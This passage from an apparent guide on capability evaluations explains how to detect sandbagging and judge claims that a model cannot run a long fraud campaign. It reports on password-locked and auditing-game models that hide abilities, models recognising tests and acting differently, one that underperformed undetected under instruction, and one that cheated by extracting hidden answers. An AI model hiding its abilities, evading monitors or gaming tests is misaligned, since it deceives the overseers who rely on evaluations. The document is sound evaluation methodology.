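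For tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Recovery failed or fell short in several cases:

- With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance stayed below the password score however many there were.
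- On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.
- Reinforcement learning worked poorly when the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward, as happened in mathematics.
- Fine-tuning on a subject that was never locked did little to unlock the others.

In a small experiment, toy models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

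Several of these problems could arise with a fraud campaign. Good demonstrations of 30 linked conversations are scarce, and reinforcement learning has little to reward if the model always drifts. The last problem affects the harmless training run with Tom, the retired gardener, because teaching a model to stay on course with a vegetable show may not bring out an ability it hides only on fraud tasks.

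These locks were also simple. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that how a real model hides its abilities might depend on context in much more complicated ways, and that those abilities might be harder to bring out.

### An auditing game with five models

In the password-lock experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which the investigators did not know. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless a password was present, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators, who were called the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 with training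 allowed. The table shows the blue team's final confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks with tools | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

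Without training, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, but also accused all three honest models of sandbagging. It recommended the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. With training, it caught Cedar but missed Oak, and still accused two honest models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models, across this game and an easier trial, are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

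The blue team's prompting tests were badly misleading. The team tried sixteen system prompts as well as worked examples, and honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Cedar, which was sandbagging, improved less than some honest models. If a drifting model doesn't improve with better prompts, that is therefore poor evidence that it is not sandbagging.

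Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did better. They correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers confirmed it afterwards. Oak gained 35 percentage points on those tasks, about 2.7 times the 13 points it gained from the password, so the demonstration must have done more than undo the sandbagging. The same kind of training also raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on science questions. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score, and training the models to stop refusing recovered nothing from either sandbagger. The second result is a reason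 not to rule out sandbagging in a helpful-only version.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on removing underperformance, which may be easier than detecting it. This advice suits an evaluator making an inability argument, because that argument fails if training keeps the widower on the plan, whatever caused the drift. The cause still matters to an evaluator who is worried that the model is misaligned, because sandbagging would itself be evidence of misalignment.

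The game tested tasks with clear right answers, so one demonstration may help much less with keeping a persona consistent through a six-week friendship. Unlike these locked models, a model that reasons about its situation might also plan to perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and hold back elsewhere.

### Quicker tests for hidden ability

Adding small random numbers to a model's weights usually makes it worse. But if something in the model is suppressing an ability, the noise may disrupt the suppression first and raise the score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested this on models that researchers had told to underperform. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% of single noise trials improved the score more than any trial did in the same model without that instruction. Noise also raised the scores of password-locked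 models, but never when they had the password.

The method gave much less clear results when Taylor and colleagues tried it after their game. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where it performed normally, compared with about 2 in their models that had only been told to underperform. A tester who saw a 6% improvement couldn't tell which group it came from. The method also takes a lot of computing on long tasks, since testing ten noise levels with five random seeds each would require 50 full campaigns.

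Another test, borrowed from clinical neuropsychology, is to check whether the model scores well below chance on multiple-choice questions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who can't answer the questions will score at chance, but someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. Small language models told to underperform did not score well below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B favoured certain answer positions instead. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

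A conversation has no chance level of performance, but testers can check which messages the model lapses in. If it lapses in 10% of ordinary messages but 90% of those where money should come up, it is probably detecting the important moments, although safety training could cause the same pattern.

Testers can also ask the model whether it is sandbagging, but some models give false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B gave three false confessions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave six, while three other models gave none.

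### When the model recognises the test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from real use, and current models often can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but that holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for honest answers by reading activations, which differed between test and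 deployment prompts in all six models it examined.

A six-week mock campaign gives the model plenty of time to notice that the teacher isn't real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar case, in which an early version of the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates activations into words indicated at several points that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well, and its written reasoning didn't raise the possibility of a test until much later.

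In a fraud test, behaving well means abandoning the fraud. A model that detects the test might therefore drop the widower persona to appear trustworthy, without intending to hide its abilities, and the testers would record this as persona drift.

Evidence on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

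The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut then fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from a few days' work on one task, but it fits with Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, so nobody outside the company can correct a test score for the effect.

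Developers also look for sandbagging in transcripts. Anthropic examined 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's biology, chemistry and cyber tests, and a grading model rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. That is mildly reassuring, but a capable model may sandbag without leaving signs in the transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do this, so the result doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted.

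Testers can reduce the problem by basing the simulated teacher on real correspondence and asking the model to tell the simulated messages from the real ones. They can also vary what the model is told about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares answers to the same data-analysis questions with and without a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability evaluation. Testers could similarly run Tom's vegetable-show campaign once as ordinary role-play and once labelled as a test of dangerous manipulation. If Tom drifts only under the label, length and difficulty can't explain the drift. If he drifts equally in both runs, the model may still have recognised the unlabelled one as a test.

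### A positive control for the whole procedure

Laboratories that test water for lead also test a sample with lead deliberately added. If the test misses that lead, its negative results on other samples mean little. An evaluator could check a drift investigation in the same way. The design below, which extends password-locking to long conversations, is a proposal that no published study appears to have tried.

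1. One team trains copies of the model to play Tom. If the system prompt contains a harmless code word, Tom stays on course for all 30 conversations. Without it, he gradually loses interest in the vegetable show from about the tenth.
2. The team confirms that each copy succeeds with the word and fails without it.
3. It adds decoys that have odd habits but no lock.
4. A second team, which knows neither the word nor which copies are locked, applies every remedy it plans to use on the real model, with the same time and budget.

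For a locked copy, the evaluator calculates the recovered share using the score with the code word instead of the fresh-context score. Suppose the copy succeeds in 80% of campaigns with the word and 10% without it. Prompts and reminders raise the 10% to 15%, a recovered share of 0.07, while fine-tuning raises it to 75%, a share of 0.93. An evaluator who used only prompts and reminders would have missed nearly all of an ability the copy is known to have, so if those methods also fail on the real model, it may still have a hidden ability.

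Recovering the goal is less conclusive than failing to, because a locked copy follows a fixed rule and doesn't resist. The number of copies matters too. If the second team recovers all of k independently built locks, the share of similar locks it would miss could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at 95% confidence. That is 45% for five copies and 26% for ten.

At least one copy should be locked on only one goal, so that it loses track of the vegetable show, for example, but still reliably recruits for the chess club. If training it on chess club recruitment doesn't get it to keep track of the vegetable show again, the testers can't assume that training on harmless goals would reveal an ability to commit fraud.

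### Signs that raise or lower suspicion

No single observation settles whether a model is sandbagging, because each has at least one other explanation.

| Observation | Suspicion | Why it isn't decisive |
|---|---|---|
| The model drifts only in dangerous campaigns | Rises | Safety training may be working, or those campaigns may be harder |
| It drifts equally in harmless campaigns | Falls | It may sandbag on everything, as Cedar did on most tasks |
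| A danger label makes the same campaign fail | Rises | The label may make the model cautious |
| One demonstration or some noise restores the goal | Rises | Honest models sometimes improve too |
| The model does far worse than its other scores suggest | Rises | The testers may expect too much |
| Its written reasoning discusses the test's consequences | Rises | It may notice the test without acting on that |
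| Its transcripts look innocent | Falls slightly | Some models can underperform without detection |

Evaluators can easily expect too much of a model. Yew was a small model that wasn't sandbagging, but the red team had padded it to look larger. The blue team expected better performance, so they found its ordinary errors suspicious.

One sign of sandbagging may change an evaluator's estimate only a little. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% estimate that a model is sandbagging, and a sign appears in 80% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for drift. Seeing the sign raises the estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to about 3%. Several signs together can change the estimate much more, but only if they are independent. Drift that appears only in fraud tasks and failure on tasks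 labeled dangerous could both come from the same safety training, so an evaluator who counted them separately would be too suspicious.

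## Classifying the remaining failures and deciding what to claim

Some mock campaigns will probably still fail after the testers have made every attempt the claim requires. An evaluator can't count all of these failures as evidence of inability, because a campaign also fails when a server crashes or an instruction is ambiguous.

### METR's three kinds of failure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for handling failures in tests of autonomous work such as programming. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after moderate further elicitation, without doing all of it first. Evaluators practise on a development set of tasks, keep a separate test set for the final score, and sort failures into three categories.

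| Category | Meaning | METR's example | Handling in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix that works on almost any task would remove it | The software cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Try to fix it on the development set, then leave whatever remains |
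| Trade-off | An easy fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave whatever remains |

In an inability argument, every failure helps the evaluator's case, so counting crashed runs as successes keeps evaluators from benefiting from bugs they leave in. METR adds that testers should never lower the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat.

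METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not confirmed that failures fall naturally into these three groups.

### Whether drift is a real failure

Some drift fits METR's definition of a spurious failure, although METR's list of real failures includes "getting distracted from or forgetting about the goal", and an evaluator could cite that line to treat drift as a limit of the model. Two extra sentences in the prompt nearly eliminated drift in Arike and colleagues' trading test, and a scaffold that reloads the museum's original instructions would prevent it in the clock guidebook.

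Behaviour that looks like drift appears elsewhere in METR's lists. The spurious failures include cases where a model assumes it is an assistant and a human is doing part of the task, or abandons the task for some favourite kind of goal. The trade-offs include writing a summary so short that it omits important information. Suppose that in the third week the widower explains the teacher's pension letter and never returns to money. He may have slipped into an assistant's habits, lost the goal when the software summarised his notes, or been unable to use an instruction from 800 messages earlier. METR would put these in three different categories, though the transcript might look the same in each case.

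METR offers some signs that a failure comes from a model's habits and is therefore spurious. An attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, and it mostly goes in the same direction each time. Drift back to the Assistant shows both signs. Anyone can see that the widower has begun to sound like customer service, and the fading characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study moved towards the models' ordinary behaviour. Drifting to football in one run and gardening in the next looks more like real failure.

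METR still has a good case for its listing. If testers treated every lapse as spurious, they could restore the goal each time the model lost it and count the run as a success, and the score would overstate what the model could do alone. Even with the listing, METR asks testers to make a good-faith effort during development to fix real failures, including drift. Some models may also have a general difficulty using old information that reminders can't fix. METR's *Resources* acknowledges that misclassified failures can make a score too low or too high.

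The listing works well as an assumption to start from, but the attempted fixes should decide the final category.

| Result of the attempts | Category | Effect on a claim about the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Reloading the goal keeps the widower on the plan, and works for unrelated goals too | Spurious | The failures don't count |
| A change works for the widower but makes the model worse at other tasks | Trade-off | The failures don't count, because the fraudster needs only this task |
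| Several different kinds of change make no difference | Real, as far as anyone knows | The failures count |

METR lets testers decide how to handle trade-offs because it wants to measure general ability. If the claim is that a model is incapable of one particular harm, a fix that works only for that harm is enough to disprove the claim.

### How much the classification can change a result

In November 2025, METR reviewed many failed runs by hand while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some failures looked genuine, but seven tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding those tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. An evaluator arguing that a model is incapable can accept that bias, since it makes the model look more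 capable.

The choice mattered far more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

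A model could cheat in a mock campaign too. If a program scores a run as a success whenever the simulated teacher types "I'll move my savings", the widower might get her to type it as part of a word game. Testers should calculate the result twice, counting the disputed runs first as successes and then as failures. If the result supports a claim of inability under only one count, they should settle what happened in those runs before making the claim.

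### When the testers can stop

The rule below adapts METR's procedure to drift. Testers can stop trying to improve the model's score when all five conditions hold:

1. They have made every attempt that the people or systems named in the claim could make.
2. They have chosen the best combination of remedies on tuning cases.
3. They have run that combination on fresh cases.
4. They have read the transcripts of the failed runs and found no spurious failures left to fix.
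5. A second team has tried to raise the score and has not improved it much.

The second condition needs its own stopping point, because testers can always try another reminder. Under METR's guidelines, testers can finish development once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of remaining failure. If new types keep appearing, they need only deal with the five biggest causes.

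For a mock campaign, the testers should divide the cases by simulated teacher, because a case isn't fresh if its teacher also appears in the tuning group. Simulated teachers are easy to create, so the testers can write 60 new ones for the final test instead of reserving a percentage of the old ones. If the best combination does much better with the tuning teachers than with the new ones, it may rely on the tuning teachers' peculiarities. In that case, METR suggests also testing a less specialised version, because overfitting can lower the score on new cases.

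To meet the fourth condition, someone has to write down why each run failed. METR asks for a short description of every run that scored below the maximum, so an outsider can check the classification against the transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows testers to scan long transcripts with a language model if they first compare a sample of its judgements with human ones.

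METR suggests using a second team as a check after the evaluators have declared that they know of no easy way to improve the score. For a claim that a model is incapable, it makes more sense to bring the team in before publication. The second team should start without the first team's notes so that it doesn't copy the same assumptions, then read the notes later to avoid repeating failed attempts. How much improvement matters depends on the claim. If the claim sets a limit of 5%, the second team's best combination should also stay below 5%.

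METR doesn't require evaluators to try every possible prompt. It asks them only to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement. It concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. METR hopes a small, experienced team could complete this level of elicitation within a month.

That answer is reasonable for a fraudster with $5,000 and three months, because testers can apply more time and skill than he has. It is weaker for open weights and for a misaligned model, because neither case has a fixed limit on attempts.

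### What a run of failures can rule out

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a negative claim as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate and supposes that the model succeeds at least that often. If results as poor as those observed would then occur no more than 5% of the time, the evaluator can reject that supposition. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied such tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

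The calculation is short when every run fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the same formula that applied to the locked copies:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 runs, the bound is about 4.9%. This is the highest success rate reasonably consistent with 60 failures, and the model's actual rate could be zero. If the rate were 4.9%, a fraudster who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

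| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last row comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). Kaur calculates that ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes about 2,995 runs without a success. If each run is a campaign of 21 conversations, that is nearly 63,000 conversations.

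A single success in 60 runs raises the upper bound on the success rate from 4.9% to 7.7%, so an evaluator who dismisses that success as a fluke understates the bound. A crashed run counted as a success under METR's rule also raises the bound, so testers should fix the bug and rerun it if they can.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which testers assess the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. It can't reduce the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a given success rate, because a model with that rate would fail every trial in a shorter series more than 5% of the time. The saving must therefore be relative to tests that allow for an occasional success.

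An evaluator who makes separate claims about several frauds has several chances to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi discuss, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With five frauds, the permitted error for each claim would fall from 5% to 1%. Excluding a 5% success rate would then require 90 straight failures for each fraud instead of 59.

### Runs that resemble each other

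These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Kaur warns against counting the messages of an adaptive campaign as separate trials, because each message depends on those before it. A mock campaign of 1,200 messages is therefore one trial. If the model drifts on day 4 and the testers record a failed message every day until day 21, they have still seen only one failure.

Whole campaigns can resemble each other too. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula:

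effective number of runs = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs in each group of similar runs, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Suppose the testers run five campaigns with each of 12 simulated teachers. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 runs carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 14%. If ρ is 1, they carry only as much as 12, and the bound is about 22%. Kaur considers this adjustment rough and recommends reporting a second interval from a model of the dependence between runs.

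When every run fails, testers can't estimate ρ from the results because the results don't vary. They can estimate it from something that does vary, such as the day of the first lapse, but using 60 different teachers is simpler. If one language model plays all the teachers, they may still share a quirk, such as becoming suspicious whenever anyone mentions money. Using several models would reduce that risk.

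### Methods that nobody tried

A statistical bound applies only to the set-up tested, so 60 failures with a plain prompt do not bound the same model's success rate with a notes file. Kaur makes the related point that a series of failures, however long, does little to settle whether a model could produce a harm under any elicitation at all.

Better elicitation can therefore be worth more than extra runs. Kaur compares how often a procedure succeeds with a model that has the ability (q₁) and with one that lacks it (q₀). After n failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by this factor:

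[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose the testers' methods never succeed with an incapable model. If they succeed with a capable model in 20% of campaigns, it would fail 60 in a row only about once in 650,000 tries, so 60 failures are strong evidence that a model is incapable. At a success rate of 1%, a capable model would fail all 60 more than half the time, and the failures would be very weak evidence. Testers can estimate this success rate, q₁, with a positive control, such as a copy of the model with a deliberately hidden ability. But Kaur notes that the estimate will be too high if the real model behaves differently when it detects a test.

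Simulated teachers also differ from real ones. A result of zero successes puts an upper bound on the success rate only for people like those in the test, unless the evaluator can show that others respond similarly.

### A model that stayed on course with help

The next two evaluations are invented. In both, testers run a shortened mock campaign of 21 simulated days, with one conversation a day, and count a run as a success only if the teacher agrees to move her savings. The claim is that a fraudster with ordinary access would succeed in fewer than 5% of such campaigns.

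The first model drifts in nearly every run until the testers begin to help it. Each row adds a remedy to those in the row above, and the last row uses teachers that the testers did not use for tuning.

| Set-up | Successes in 60 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3 | 1% to 14% |
| Better prompt | 14 | 13% to 36% |
| Better prompt and reminders | 33 | 42% to 68% |
| Better prompt, reminders and scaffold | 51 | 73% to 93% |

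The inability claim fails. It had little support even at the start, since three successes in 60 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. Reporting that the model "drifted in 95% of runs" would have been accurate but misleading.

The testers could have stopped after the better prompt, because 14 successes already put the rate well above 5%. The later results are still useful because they show that the model can complete most campaigns with tools an ordinary user could set up, and that its early drift came mainly from the set-up. If the fresh-context score had been 54 out of 60, the recovered share would have been 0.94.

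The evaluator may write, "Version X completed 3 of 60 simulated 21-day campaigns with a plain prompt and 51 of 60 with a better prompt, reminders and a notes file, so its drift is not evidence that it is incapable of this task."

Real teachers may be more suspicious than simulated ones, so the result doesn't show that 85% of real victims would lose their savings. A developer could still argue on those grounds that the model isn't a capable fraudster, but would need separate evidence, because drift no longer supports that conclusion.

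### A model that failed every time

The second model completes none of its 60 campaigns with any of the four set-ups. The final 60 runs use new teachers. The second team also gets no successes in 60 runs, and the tests for sandbagging find nothing suspicious.

The testers first need to check that the task is possible. If a skilled person playing the widower also fails with every simulated teacher, the teachers are too suspicious and the testers can't conclude anything about the model from its score of zero. METR similarly applies its whole procedure to a reference model and checks whether the score is reasonable.

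The upper bound for the first team's best set-up is 4.9%, based on that set-up's 60 runs on new teachers. Pooling all 240 of the team's runs would lower the bound to 1.2%, but that figure would describe an average over four set-ups, three of which a determined fraudster wouldn't choose.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests dividing a task into smaller steps when the model never completes all of it. Suppose half of the runs lapse within three days, and the daily chance of a lapse stays constant. Then the chance of lasting 21 days is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. A model with that success rate would fail 60 campaigns in a row more than half the time, but on average it would complete two or three of the 300 that a busy fraudster might run. If every run instead fails on the day the widower first mentions money, this calculation doesn't apply, and the testers should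 concentrate on that conversation.

The evaluator may write: "Version X completed none of 60 independent simulated 21-day campaigns with the best prompt, reminders and scaffold we found in 200 hours. Its success rate in that set-up was therefore below about 4.9%, at 95% confidence. We did not test fine-tuning or steering, and this result does not cover people who hold the weights or a model acting for itself."

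That claim is much narrower than "the model can't run a three-week fraud". The 60 failures are only just enough to support the 5% limit, and a 1% limit would need about 240 more in the same set-up. If the transcripts show that drift caused all 60, the claim is also more fragile than it looks from the count alone, because one new remedy could turn many of those failures into successes at once. If the failures had several unrelated causes, they would be harder to remove.

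### What to disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. A reader who has only a percentage can't calculate a bound. For a claim based on drift, the evaluator should disclose:

- the full claim, with the model version, hosting service, context window and active safeguards
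- the number of whole campaigns, successes and different simulated teachers, with an upper bound and the assumed dependence between runs
- every prompt, reminder schedule, scaffold and training method that the testers tried, including those that made no difference, with the hours and money spent
- the division between tuning and final cases, and any plan that the testers registered before they began
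- the reason for each failure, the runs that the testers excluded or repeated, and the score with disputed runs counted each way
- the results of the positive control, the sandbagging tests and the second team's attempt
- the methods that nobody tried, and why.

The evaluator should also say which facts came from the developer and whether anyone checked them. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assurances, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and said it had not verified them. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication.

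If full transcripts would help a fraudster, the evaluator can publish the counts and let an independent reviewer read the rest.

### When to test again

A claim about the second model holds only while the conditions of the test still apply. The evaluator should name in advance the changes that would reopen it:

- The developer updates the model, enlarges its context window or adds a memory that lasts between conversations.
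- The developer begins to sell fine-tuning, or someone publishes or steals the weights.
- Someone reports a prompt, reminder or scaffold that reduces drift in a similar model.
- Investigators find a real fraud in which the model kept to a plan for longer than it did in the tests.
- The testers learn of a fault in the model or the software they used.

Faults of this kind do occur. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations.

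The claim also needs an expiry date, because an improvement may spread before the evaluator hears of it. *Safety Cases* recommends a large margin of safety for the same reason. METR built in such a margin by projecting OpenAI's progress six months ahead. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but based its risk judgement on an upper bound of 20 hours. The second model's upper bound of 4.9% leaves almost no margin below the 5% limit, so the evaluator should set an early expiry date or run many more campaigns first.
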